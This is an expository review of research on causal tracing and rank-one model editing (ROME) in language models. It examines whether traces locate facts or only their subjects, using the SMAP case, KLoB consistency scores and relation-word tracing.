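# Whether causal tracing locates a fact or only its subject

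## How causal tracing works and what ROME concluded from it

Researchers use causal tracing to look for where a language model recalls a fact. They add noise to part of a prompt so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restore one piece of the original computation at a time and record which pieces bring the answer back. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, adapted the method from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They used the results to design Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one fact by rewriting weights in one layer.

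Researchers disagree about what causal tracing locates. In *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) traced facts about the Japanese pop group SMAP and concluded that the method seems to find the area tied to SMAP itself, not the whole fact that SMAP was created in Japan. If so, a trace shows where a model processes a name but does not show where it stores facts about whatever the name refers to.

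### Facts, tokens and layers

Researchers in this area write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model should produce the object as its next word.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, the token's embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the model behind most of the 2022 results, has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. After each layer every token position holds a vector called a hidden state, and each layer updates it by addition:

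new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

The attention part moves information between positions, and in GPT-style models only from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) processes each position separately. It consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them.

Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the model processes "Needle" in the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" without access to the words "is in downtown". Any retrieval at that position therefore happens before the model has information about which fact is needed to complete the prompt.

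### Three runs of one prompt

Meng and colleagues ran the model three times on each prompt. In the clean run, the model processed a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" as usual, and they saved every hidden state.

In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. Noise of only one standard deviation barely lowers the probability of the correct answer, which leaves little to restore. The experimenter leaves the relation words intact, a choice that later drew objections. The model loses much of the information about which landmark the prompt names, so the probability of "Seattle" drops.

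The third run starts from the same damaged embeddings, but the experimenter overwrites the hidden state at one token and one layer with the state saved from the clean run. The model then computes everything later from this mixture of damaged and clean states. Repeating the run for every token and layer gives a grid of scores, one for each hidden state.

Two differences in probability summarise the result, with o standing for the correct object:

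Total effect = P(o in the clean run) − P(o in the corrupted run)

Indirect effect = P(o in the corrupted run with one state restored) − P(o in the corrupted run)

The total effect is the damage done by the noise, and the indirect effect is the part of that damage that one clean state repairs. A high indirect effect does not show that the state is necessary for the answer. As *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out, putting clean states into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient. Testing whether they are necessary requires putting corrupted states into a clean run.

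### The early site and the late site

In their main experiment, Meng and colleagues used 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The model gave the correct object an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted run. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Restoring single states helped most in two regions. The late site is in the last layers at the final token of the prompt. An effect there was expected, because the model computes its prediction from the last layer's state at that token, so restoring that state restores the prediction completely. The early site, which was a new finding, is in the middle layers at the last subject token, several words before the model has to answer. Restoring one state there recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15, which is almost half of the total effect.

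They then restored only MLP outputs or only attention outputs to find which part of the layer was responsible. At the last subject token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. These figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers together, because restoring the output of a single MLP or attention module generally had a negligible effect. The evidence therefore points to a band of MLP layers that contribute jointly, rather than to a single layer that stores a fact.

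A further test supports the role of the MLP layers. Restoring a clean state at a low layer of the last subject token might bring the answer back because the state already holds what the model needs, or because the MLP layers above process it further. To distinguish these explanations, Meng and colleagues restored the state but froze that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. The lowest layers then lost their causal effect, while states at higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs produced no such pattern. The natural interpretation is that low-layer states identify the subject, the middle MLP layers add something the answer depends on, and states above them already contain it.

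The results vary considerably between prompts, which the averages don't show. Restoring the most effective state at the last subject token, chosen separately for each prompt, raised the average score to 19.5%, more than restoring any one fixed layer did, so the decisive layer differs from fact to fact. Sometimes the decisive token isn't the last one in the subject. For "Windows Media Player", restoring the state at "Windows" recovered the manufacturer, and for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", the word "Electric" contributed little.

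The 2022 numbers come from one model of the GPT-2 generation, and later work reproduces the pattern only in part. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found both sites in LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They also found both in LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion models that fill in masked words using the context before and after them. The early peaks in the diffusion models were weaker and more spread out.

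Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, agree about GPT and LLaMA but disagree about Qwen. In their traces of Qwen-based models, attention in the earliest layers contributed more at the last subject token than the MLP did. Park and Jo also saw early attention contribute in Qwen, but only secondarily. Model size may explain some of the difference, since Choe and colleagues' main Qwen results come from 1.5-billion-parameter models.

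How much of the early site's effect is attributed to the MLPs also depends partly on the width of the ten-layer window. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that restoring ten MLP layers at once at the subject has a strong effect in LLaDA-8B. When layers were restored one at a time, no MLP layer raised the probability of the answer by more than about 0.03, whereas attention in the first layer raised it by about 0.23.

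### The storage hypothesis

Based on these traces, Meng and colleagues proposed that each MLP in the middle layers takes "inputs that encode a subject" and produces "outputs that recall memorized properties about that subject". In their account, the outputs of successive layers add up at the last subject token, and attention in the high layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt, where the model uses it to answer. The hypothesis therefore locates a factual association in the MLP modules of the middle layers, which recall it while the model processes the last token of the subject.

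They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact equally well. This goes well beyond what the traces show, but it can be tested. If it is right, rewriting just one of those layers should be enough to change a fact.

### Writing one new fact into one layer

ROME treats the MLP as a memory that returns a value when given a key. The idea comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which studied single neurons. In this account, each neuron has a key, which responds to a pattern in the text, and a value, which favours certain next words. The layer's output is the sum of the values, each weighted by how strongly its key responds.

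Meng and colleagues used a coarser picture, in which the whole vector of neuron activations is one key and the output of the MLP's second matrix, W, is the value. A matrix can store many such pairs if multiplying it by each key gives approximately the right value. Changing a fact then means adding a pair. For example, adding the new triple (Space Needle, located in, Paris) takes three steps.

1. **Find the key.** The experimenter feeds the model short random texts that each end with the subject, reads the neuron activations at the last subject token in the chosen layer, and averages them. Call the result k′. The averaging removes the influence of whatever happens to precede the name.

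2. **Find the value.** The experimenter searches by gradient descent for a vector v′ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token. The search uses the full prompt, relation words included. A second term in the objective penalises changes to the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains the kind of thing it was. No weights change during this step.

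3. **Write the pair.** The experimenter replaces W with a new matrix W′:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k′)ᵀ, where Λ = (v′ − Wk′) / ((C⁻¹k′)ᵀk′)

Here Wk′ is the value that the old matrix returns for the subject's key, so v′ − Wk′ is the correction needed. The matrix C describes how keys are distributed in ordinary text; Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 activation vectors computed on Wikipedia. The superscript ᵀ turns a column vector into a row, and C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. Λ is the correction divided by a single number, chosen so that multiplying W′ by k′ gives Wk′ + (v′ − Wk′), which is exactly v′. The method is named for the added term, which is a column times a row and therefore a matrix of rank one.

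For any other key k, the output changes by Λ multiplied by the number (C⁻¹k′)ᵀk. When this number is near zero, the output barely changes, and using C keeps the total disturbance to the stored pairs as small as possible. But a prompt that mentions the Space Needle produces a key close to k′ whether the question is about the tower's city, its height or its architect. The matrix then adds nearly the same correction each time, which is relevant to the failures that researchers later found in edited models.

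Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL at layer 18 using CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts built to test such edits. The edited model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases on the original prompt and 96.4% on paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the correct object the higher probability 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. They also tried the edit at other layers and tokens, and it worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, the same location that causal tracing had identified. They took this match as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

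That last step has not held up well. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared traces and edits for 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completes correctly. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in how well ROME edits succeeded, and adding each fact's tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, including layers where tracing a given fact showed little effect. A successful edit shows that one can write a fact at a layer, but this is weak evidence that the model stored the original there.

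### What the key stands for

Later papers describe this memory in two incompatible ways.

- **Reading (a):** the key represents the subject, and the value bundles the subject's properties, each a relation together with its object.
- **Reading (b):** the key represents the subject and the relation together, and the value represents the object.

ROME asserts something close to (a). Meng and colleagues describe the first step of the edit as choosing a key "to Select the Subject", and their formula for the key contains random prefixes and the subject's name but not the relation. They describe the value as encoding the relation and the new object "as a property of" the subject. The relation enters the edit only through the prompt used to search for v′. The match with (a) is loose in one respect, because (a) covers multiple properties, while the search for v′ targets a single property and protects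 the others only through the penalty on "Space Needle is a".

*SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) explicitly states reading (a). To edit "Chrome was developed by Google", it takes the key from the last token of "Chrome" and says that this key encodes the entity, while the value encodes both the relation and the attribute. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which confines each edit to directions that leave other stored keys undisturbed, states reading (b), in which keys encode the subject and relation and values encode the object. *EvoEdit* (2025) describes keys and values in the same way as *AlphaEdit*.

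The disagreement is mainly about how to describe the procedure. When Park and colleagues restate the AlphaEdit update, they attribute its key to the entity alone. Reading (b) cannot be literally right for prompts of the usual form, in which the name comes before the relation, because a GPT-style model has not yet processed the relation words when it computes the key at the last subject token. It could hold where the relation comes first, or in a diffusion model, whose attention runs in both directions. Reading (b) does describe the model as a whole, which takes in a subject and a relation and returns an object. Researchers may have carried that description over to the single layer.

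The meaning of the SMAP result depends on which reading is right. If (b) were true, "SMAP, created in" and "SMAP, type of" would have separate keys, and failing to tell the two facts apart would count against the method. Under (a), both facts go through the same key at the same token, so ROME's hypothesis roughly predicts that their traces will land in the same place.

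## The KnowEdit test: three questions about one band

Zhang and colleagues wrote their paper mainly to survey methods for changing facts in language models and compare them on KnowEdit, a benchmark they built, not to test that prediction. The traces come in a short section near the end. They had already found that edited models often fail to use a new fact in further reasoning, and they cite Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing barely predicts where an edit will succeed. Both results made them sceptical of locating methods, so they ran what they call a simple analysis of causal tracing, using another group's benchmark.

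### Three criteria for a locating method

*KLoB* (Ju and Zhang, 2023) is a benchmark for the locating step of locate-then-edit methods, such as ROME. (Zheng Zhang is not the Ningyu Zhang who led the KnowEdit paper.) These methods choose a place in the model and then change the weights there, assuming that a small subset of the parameters holds most factual knowledge. Taking this assumption as given, Ju and Zhang propose three criteria that a reliable locating method would have to meet. They published the benchmark without testing any method on it.

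Consistency means that the result should not depend on wording. For example, Ju and Zhang's templates turn the fact that soppressata, a cured sausage, comes from Italy into three unfinished sentences: "Soppressata was created in the country of", "The country where creation of Soppressata took place is" and "Soppressata has its birthplace in the country of". A locating method should find the same parameters for all three. The subset for this criterion, KLoB-c, has 13,675 examples covering 32 relations.

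Relevance concerns chains of facts. The prompt "The capital city of the country where Soppressata was created is" should end in "Rome", and the model needs the fact about Italy to get there by reasoning. So the results for the single fact and the chain should be more alike than the results for unrelated facts. KLoB-r has 9,548 pairs of a single fact and a chain.

Unbiasedness checks for false positives. Ju and Zhang replace the words of their sentences with random English words, which leaves no fact to find. A locating method should then score all parameters about equally, whereas some should stand out when the sentence contains a real fact.

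Zhang and colleagues applied the first two criteria and left out unbiasedness, which fits causal tracing badly because a string of random words has no subject to add noise to and no correct answer to restore. Still, the omission leaves a gap. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that tracing will not show decisive layers when the answer to a prompt isn't a fact. A milder control, such as ordinary sentences with predictable but non-factual endings, could test that claim.

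The KLoB paper's list of templates also contains errors. The relation "is named after" is paired with the sentences for "is the capital of", and the relation for the country where something is located is paired with sentences about headquarters. If the dataset contains the same errors, about 7% of the KLoB-c examples test the wrong relation. The three sentences in each example would still paraphrase one another, so the errors would probably have little effect on a consistency test.

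### What RSim measures

Ju and Zhang score consistency and relevance with a number called relative similarity, or RSim:

RSim = max((Sim_cand − Sim_all) / (1 − Sim_all), 0)

In their version, a locating result is the set of parameters a method ranks highest, and the similarity of two results is the fraction of parameters they share. Sim_cand is the average similarity within one example, such as the three phrasings of the soppressata fact. Sim_all is the average similarity between that example's results and the results for everything else in the subset. Causal tracing intervenes on whole layers, so Zhang and colleagues counted shared layers instead of shared parameters.

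Suppose a researcher keeps the five highest-scoring layers for each prompt. Two phrasings of one fact share four of their five layers, so Sim_cand is 0.8. Facts in general share three of five, so Sim_all is 0.6. Then

RSim = (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5

The phrasings' agreement is halfway between the background level for facts in general, where RSim would be 0, and perfect agreement, where it would be 1.

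Now suppose the average similarities are 0.95 for phrasings of one fact and 0.9 for facts in general. RSim is 0.05 / 0.1, again 0.5. But here nearly every prompt leads to the same layers, whatever it is about, while in the earlier case the layers varied a good deal. RSim alone doesn't distinguish these situations, which have different implications for where a model stores its facts.

The method of calculating Sim_all also affects RSim. To save computation, Ju and Zhang approximate Sim_all by comparing each result with one built from the whole subset's average scores. A result usually resembles the average more than it resembles another individual result, so this approximation tends to raise Sim_all and lower RSim. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they used it.

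### Scores below 0.6

Zhang and colleagues report that RSim was below 0.6 for both consistency and relevance when they counted more than five layers. They take this to mean that the traces for related chains and for unrelated facts "didn't show much difference".

That is a strong reading of the number. Ju and Zhang set no pass mark, and their relevance criterion only requires related facts to be more alike than unrelated ones, so any RSim clearly above zero meets it. A score of 0.5 would mean that tracing does detect the relation between a fact and its chain, though imperfectly. Consistency is a stricter test, since two phrasings of one fact should ideally give identical results, and a score below 0.6 is a real shortfall. The reported result also covers only sets of more than five layers, so the few highest-scoring layers, which matter most to anyone choosing where to edit, may have agreed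 better than that.

Two details make the result harder to use. In the section on locating, Zhang and colleagues don't name the model they traced. The most likely candidate is Llama2-7b-chat, which they used in their editing experiments, and Ju and Zhang had used the related Llama2-7b to filter out facts that were hard to recall. Zhang and colleagues also swap the names of the two subsets, describing KLoB-r as the test of consistency and KLoB-c as the test of relevance. Both scores fell below 0.6, so the swap doesn't change the main result, but anyone comparing the two curves in their plot has to check which is which.

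Some of the inconsistency may also come from word order. In "Soppressata was created in the country of", the model reaches the name before any of the relation words. In "The country where creation of Soppressata took place is", it has already processed "country" and "creation" when it gets to the name. A GPT-style model therefore has different information at the last subject token and could reasonably compute something different there. Under Ju and Zhang's criterion, this difference is a failure of the locating method, but it might accurately reflect what the model does.

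Work at a finer scale suggests that wording does matter. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) compared individual neurons instead of layers, using three methods to find the neurons most associated with an answer. For each fact, it measured how consistent the selected neurons were across phrasings. Facts with low consistency were common under all three methods, in different models and for different relations. The study didn't use causal tracing, so it can't confirm the RSim scores, but it makes it less likely that the low consistency they show comes only from counting whole layers.

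### The SMAP traces

To illustrate the scores, Zhang and colleagues traced three prompts about the group SMAP. The correct answer to the first is Japan, the country where SMAP was created. The second requires a further step, from Japan to its language, so the correct answer is "Japanese". The third uses what they call an unrelated fact, that SMAP is a type of "seminal group".

Under the relevance criterion, the traces for Japan and Japanese should resemble each other more than either resembles the trace for the type of group. Zhang and colleagues found no such pattern. They describe all three facts as "possibly related to the same place around 5 layers", which could mean a place near the fifth layer or a band about five layers wide. They also note that ROME edits the fifth layer for different kinds of knowledge, which slightly favours the first reading.

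From this they conclude that causal tracing methods "seem to just locate the area that is related to the entity itself", and not the whole fact. The "seem" is appropriate, because the conclusion rests on questions about one pop group and a set of middling scores. The wording is a little firmer in the paper's introduction, where locating "tends to pinpoint only the areas related to the entity in question".

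A model could answer the two-step question by recalling that SMAP is from Japan and then looking up the language of Japan, or it could have learned during training to associate SMAP directly with "Japanese". Zhang and colleagues say they cannot tell which is happening. The trace would probably look much the same either way, because both routes start by retrieving information from the name "SMAP", which is where the experimenter adds the noise. The overlap between the two traces is therefore weak evidence about how the model stores either fact.

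### The missing control

All three prompts are about SMAP. The traces show that changing the relation made little difference to the layers, but the subject never changes, so one cannot attribute the layers to SMAP.

An obvious control would be to trace "Soppressata was created in the country of" alongside the SMAP prompt. The relation would then stay the same while the subject changed. The possible explanations make different predictions about the two comparisons:

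| What determines the layers | Two facts about SMAP | "Created in" for SMAP and soppressata |
|---|---|---|
| The whole fact | Different layers | Different layers |
| The relation | Different layers | Same layers |
| The entity | Same layers | Different layers |
| A general stage of recall | Same layers | Same layers |

Zhang and colleagues made only the comparison in the middle column, which is evidence against the explanations in the top two rows but not the other two. They favor the entity explanation, but a general stage of recall, in which the model looks up whatever name it has just read, fits the SMAP traces equally well.

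The RSim scores are slight evidence against the entity explanation. In both KLoB subsets, the sentences within an example share a subject, while the background level comes from the whole subset and so mostly from other subjects. If each entity had its own characteristic layers, the layers for sentences about soppressata would match one another far more closely than they matched the rest, and RSim would be high. Zhang and colleagues found it to be middling at best. They describe the low scores and the SMAP case as two views of the same thing, but they use "unrelated" differently in each, since an unrelated fact in the benchmark is usually about a different subject, while in the case study it is another fact about SMAP.

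This doesn't establish a general stage of recall either. RSim would also be low if the traces were noisy and all agreed poorly with one another. Separating the two possibilities requires Sim_all on its own. A high value would suggest a shared band, and a low value would suggest scattered results. The 1,000 traces by Meng and colleagues give some support to a shared band, since their average peaks clearly in the middle layers even though the prompts cover many different subjects. If every entity had its own layers, averaging should have flattened that peak. But the best layer varied from prompt to prompt, so it may still depend partly on the entity or the fact.

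A proper test would need data built for it. *Beyond Individual Facts* (2024) notes that the facts Meng and colleagues traced follow no particular theme, which makes similarities between related facts hard to see. It addresses this with a larger dataset that divides facts into categories. The same approach would work for SMAP. Researchers could trace many subjects, each with many relations, and compare how much the layers shift when only the subject changes with how much they shift when only the relation changes.

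### Same layer, different key

If that test showed that every fact traces to the same few layers, the result would count against using tracing to choose a layer for one particular fact, but not against ROME's account of storage.

Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. They never claimed that different facts sit in different layers. "SMAP" and "Soppressata" produce different keys, so the same weight matrix can return different properties for each. Two prompts can therefore have identical traces at every layer while the model retrieves different properties. If this account is right, many facts should share layers, so a score that counts shared layers cannot refute it.

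Layers are also a coarse unit for the comparison. Each hidden state is the previous one plus an update, so neighbouring layers hold similar information and tend to get similar scores. When experimenters restore a window of ten MLP layers, windows centred on adjacent layers share nine layers. With or without such windows, the top five layers for a prompt will often be consecutive, and two blocks of five that are one layer apart have a similarity of 0.8. Much of the overlap between facts could arise because neighbouring layers get similar scores.

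Examining single weights, as Ju and Zhang intended, would help less than one might expect. A ROME edit adds Λ(C⁻¹k′)ᵀ to the weight matrix, so each column changes in proportion to the corresponding entry of C⁻¹k′, which depends on the subject's key. Zhang and colleagues found that ROME's changes concentrate in one or a few columns. Because the key comes from the subject alone, two edits about SMAP in the same layer would change the columns in the same proportions, whether they concerned its country or its genre. Only Λ, which carries the correction to the value, would differ. A benchmark that compared the most heavily changed columns would therefore again identify the subject.

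To test ROME's account, one would have to look at the vectors themselves, because overlap between layers doesn't show how similar they are or what they contain. One could check whether the keys for "SMAP" stay close together across different sentences and far from those for other groups, and whether the values the layer returns contain both Japan and the type of group.

The SMAP traces support a narrower claim than the verdict. Three different questions about one subject led to about the same layers, so a trace of this kind is poor evidence that those layers hold one fact rather than another about that subject. This undercuts the common description of a bright patch on a causal tracing grid as the place where the model stores "SMAP was created in Japan".

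Zhang and colleagues hope that a better understanding of how models organise knowledge will allow more precise edits, and add that "currently manipulating only the MLP weights is not enough". Their traces don't establish this, since finding several facts in the same layers does not show that a model also keeps part of them in its attention weights. Their editing experiments are better support, because every method had trouble carrying a new fact over to related questions. But that evidence is mixed, since the method they rate best overall, a form of fine-tuning they call FT-M, changes the weights of a single MLP layer, which they chose from ROME's causal tracing results.

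## Tracing the relation words instead of the subject

The standard causal trace adds noise to the subject's name and leaves the rest of the prompt intact. In a GPT-style model, noise on "Space Needle" cannot affect the hidden states of words that come before the name, so restoring those states changes nothing and their indirect effect is exactly zero. The hidden states of later words do change, but only because those words attend to the damaged name. The trace therefore follows information about the subject through the model and cannot show where the model processes the relation. If tracing seems to find only the subject and not the fact about it, this may be because it damages only the subject.

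In an appendix, Meng and colleagues corrupted the token after the subject as well as the subject itself. The effects became somewhat weaker, which they attribute to the model being less able to process the relation, but the early peak stayed at the last subject token and still came mainly from the MLP layers. This rules out one trivial explanation of the early peak, that restoration works best at whichever corrupted token comes last.

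Adding noise to one extra token is only a partial test, though. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the extra noise falls on "is" and leaves "in downtown" clean, so the model still has most of the information about which fact it needs. Noise on a later token also can't affect the states at the name. The corrupted state at "Needle" is the same with or without the extra noise, and so is the clean state that replaces it. Restoring it repairs the same damage as before, so a peak should appear there either way. Finding out where the relation matters requires adding noise to the relation words and leaving the name clean.

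### Noise on the relation words

In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL and repeated it in GPT-J and Llama-2. They corrupted the relation words, then restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers at each position. Restoring them at the last relation token raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.23 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and 3.15 in GPT-J. No other position averaged more than 0.06. These figures are averages over all layers, so they aren't comparable with the peaks that subject noise produced at the best layers.

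The evidence from Llama-2 is much weaker. The last relation token again scored highest, but with only 0.06 points, against 0.01 or 0.02 elsewhere. Liu and colleagues describe the trend as similar to GPT-2 XL's. The effect may be small because the noise barely lowered the probability of the right answer, or because restoring a few layers repaired little of the damage. They don't report the total effect, which would distinguish these explanations. Their figures for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are also identical at every position except the last relation token. This is odd for models of such different sizes and may be a copying error.

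The near-zero scores at the subject's tokens mean little. When the relation words come after the name, noise on them cannot change the activations at the name, so restoring those activations has no effect. Relation noise therefore cannot test the early site in these prompts, just as subject noise cannot test any words before the name.

Liu and colleagues also examined what the hidden state at the last relation token contains. They passed the state from each layer through the model's output head, as if it came from the final layer, and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. They counted how many were on a list of 200 possible answers for the relation, collected from Wikidata. In GPT-2 XL, the share of tokens on the list rose from the first layer until about layer 36 of 48 and then levelled off. Cancelling the MLP updates at the last relation token reduced this share much more than cancelling the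 attention updates.

One of their examples is "Evan Dimas Darmono is a native speaker of". At layer 15, the top ten tokens include "color" and "flu" alongside "English" and "language". By layer 35, they include English, Arabic, Sanskrit, Hindi and Italian. Darmono is an Indonesian footballer, but Indonesian is not among the ten. The list contains the right kind of answer, but little in it reflects the subject.

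Liu and colleagues conclude that the model extracts its answer from the relation-related words, because these include the correct object for 68% of the facts in GPT-2 XL and 83% in GPT-J. But the percentages refer to the Wikidata lists, not to the words that the hidden states ranked highest, so they mostly show how well 200 entries cover the answers in the dataset. Liu and colleagues also report that the answer's rank improves across layers as the share of relation-related words grows, with a correlation of 0.97 in GPT-2 XL and 0.73 in GPT-J. Any two quantities that increase with depth will correlate, whether or not one depends on the other.

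Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, traced the relation words in 1,207 facts and found a larger role for attention than subject tracing had shown. Effects were strong in the last layers of the final token, in the early layers of the corrupted relation tokens, and in the middle attention layers at the last corrupted token. An earlier version of the study, *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (2023), reported that freezing the attention outputs at their corrupted values made a clear difference in layers 10 to 20. Meng and colleagues saw no such pattern when they froze attention after adding noise to the subject. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model's parameters represent relations and entities separately and that attention modules hold much of the knowledge about relations.

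It isn't entirely clear what the score measures. The paper's 2023 version defines it as the probability of the relation, while the 2024 version refers to the probability of the final prediction. The 2024 definition is probably the right one, because a prompt that contains the relation words, so that the experimenter can corrupt them, can't easily also ask for them as the answer.

### A peak at the end of the prompt

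In "Marco Reus is a citizen of", the last relation token is also the last token of the prompt, and restoring the late layers there brings the answer back no matter which tokens the experimenter damaged. When Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject, restoring the attention outputs around layer 32 at the last token raised the average probability of the correct answer from about 8.5% to 16.5%. So a strong attention effect at the last token is not specific to the relation.

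Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the peak tracks the end of the prompt. Some of their prompts put most of the relation before the name, as in "The mother tongue language of Isabelle Breitman is". Restoring outputs at those earlier words added only 0.03 points in the two GPT models. The large effect was at the last token, here "is", which carries almost no information about the relation. This is what one would expect if the trace mainly shows where the model assembles its answer, though Liu and colleagues call the small contribution of the earlier words surprising.

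The build-up of relation-related words has the same problem. After "is a native speaker of", the plausible next words are languages. A model that gradually narrows down its next word would show more languages at deeper layers, wherever it stores its knowledge of the relation. Longer prompts could separate the relation words from the end of the prompt. In "Marco Reus is a citizen of a country, and its name is", for example, "citizen" is well away from the end, so a peak there would be much better evidence that the model processes the relation at the relation words.

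### Editing by relation and by entity

Wei and colleagues also used editing to look for separate storage. They reasoned that a fact is the same whether one asks for its object or its relation, so editing it with one kind of prompt should also change the answer to the other. An entity prompt has the form "What is the twin city of Lyon? It is", with the answer "Beirut". A relation prompt has the form "The relation between Lyon and Beirut is", with the answer "twin city".

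The headline scores are success rates, meaning the share of cases in which the edited model gives the desired answer a higher probability than its competitor. The 2023 version also gives the average difference between those two probabilities. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, the results were:

| Edit made through | Tested on | Success rate | Average difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation prompts | Relation prompts | 99.99% | 86.7 |
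| Relation prompts | Entity prompts | 27.92% | −3.7 |
| Entity prompts | Entity prompts | 99.93% | 97.94 |
| Entity prompts | Relation prompts | 96.12% | 0.17 |

Going by the success rates, entity edits carry over to relation prompts, but relation edits don't carry over to entity prompts. Most of this asymmetry disappears in the last column. After an entity edit, the desired relation is ahead by only 0.17 points, so the high success rate reflects a tiny advantage in nearly every case. That advantage may not come from the edit. When Wei and colleagues made entity edits with another method, which changes a few selected neurons, it succeeded on only 30.45% of entity prompts but 83.42% of relation prompts. Relation prompts evidently give high scores even when the edit has mostly failed.

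The 27.92% should also be compared with a baseline. Unedited GPT-2 XL already prefers the new object in 22.2% of cases in the test by Meng and colleagues, whose dataset Wei and colleagues adapted. Relation edits therefore changed the model's preferences on entity prompts only slightly. In both directions, the edit mostly affected the kind of prompt used to make it.

This is weak evidence for separate stores of entities and relations. Meng and colleagues had already noted that ROME's edits are directional. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" express the same relation but require separate edits. The prompts that Wei and colleagues compare differ even more, since only one of them includes the object, which the model must supply for the other. A model could fail to connect them because it learned to complete the two kinds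 of sentence separately.

### Gathering attributes, then choosing one

The two kinds of trace are consistent if recalling a fact takes several steps at different positions. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) proposed such an account, based on about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In this account, early MLP layers first add many attributes of the subject to the state at the subject's last token. Information about the relation then reaches the final position of the prompt. Finally, attention at that position selects the attribute the relation specifies.

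Their main experiment blocked attention from the final position to chosen words, without adding noise, and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. Each block covered a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, and this drop came at earlier layers. Information about the relation thus reaches the final position before information about the subject, even in prompts that put the words in a different order.

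To study the gathering step, Geva and colleagues decoded the state at the last subject token, as Liu and colleagues later did for the last relation token. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL include Marvel, Ultron, comics, armor and Stark. In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens came from a set of words found in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Cancelling ten early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

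They then examined what attention adds at the final position. In 68.2% of GPT-2 XL's prompts, decoding the attention update from at least one layer by itself gave the model's eventual answer as the top word, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates. The same answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state, so attention does much more than copy the most prominent attribute.

On this account, each trace peaks where a clean state can repair the step that the noise damaged. Noise on the subject disrupts the step that gathers its attributes, and a clean state at the last subject token restores them. When the relation follows the name, noise on the relation leaves those attributes intact but disrupts the step that selects among them at the end of the prompt. Like ROME's hypothesis, this account predicts similar traces for different questions about SMAP.

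Noise on the relation may stop the final position from selecting the right attribute. If so, restoring the attention output supplies the result of a successful selection. This would explain the attention effects that Wei and colleagues found without requiring the attention weights to store anything about the relation. However, Geva and colleagues have more direct evidence that attention weights store some facts. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) whose weights linked the subject to the answer. This analysis is approximate because it applies the head's weights to word embeddings instead of the states that the head receives.

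How fully the relation controls the choice is less certain. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) measured how much each attention head directly raises or lowers the score of each possible next word, mainly in the model Pythia-2.8B. Some heads draw on the subject and promote its attributes, even irrelevant ones. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head promotes "basketball". Other heads draw on the relation words, here "country of", and promote many countries, whoever the subject is. Some heads do both, and MLP layers also promote answers that fit the relation.

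In this account, the model adds the contributions. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", information from the subject favours Italy and Rome, while information from the relation favours Italy and Spain. The model answers Italy because both favour it. This would explain why Liu and colleagues saw relation-related words build up at the final position, and why a list of languages could appear there without the footballer's own language. It also suggests that they overstated their finding when they said the model extracts the answer from those words, because the relation supplies a range of candidates and information from the subject is still needed to favour one of them. But Chughtai and colleagues used a small handwritten dataset, and their preliminary results suggest that heads drawing on the relation depend more on the subject in larger models.

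### Traces in newer kinds of model

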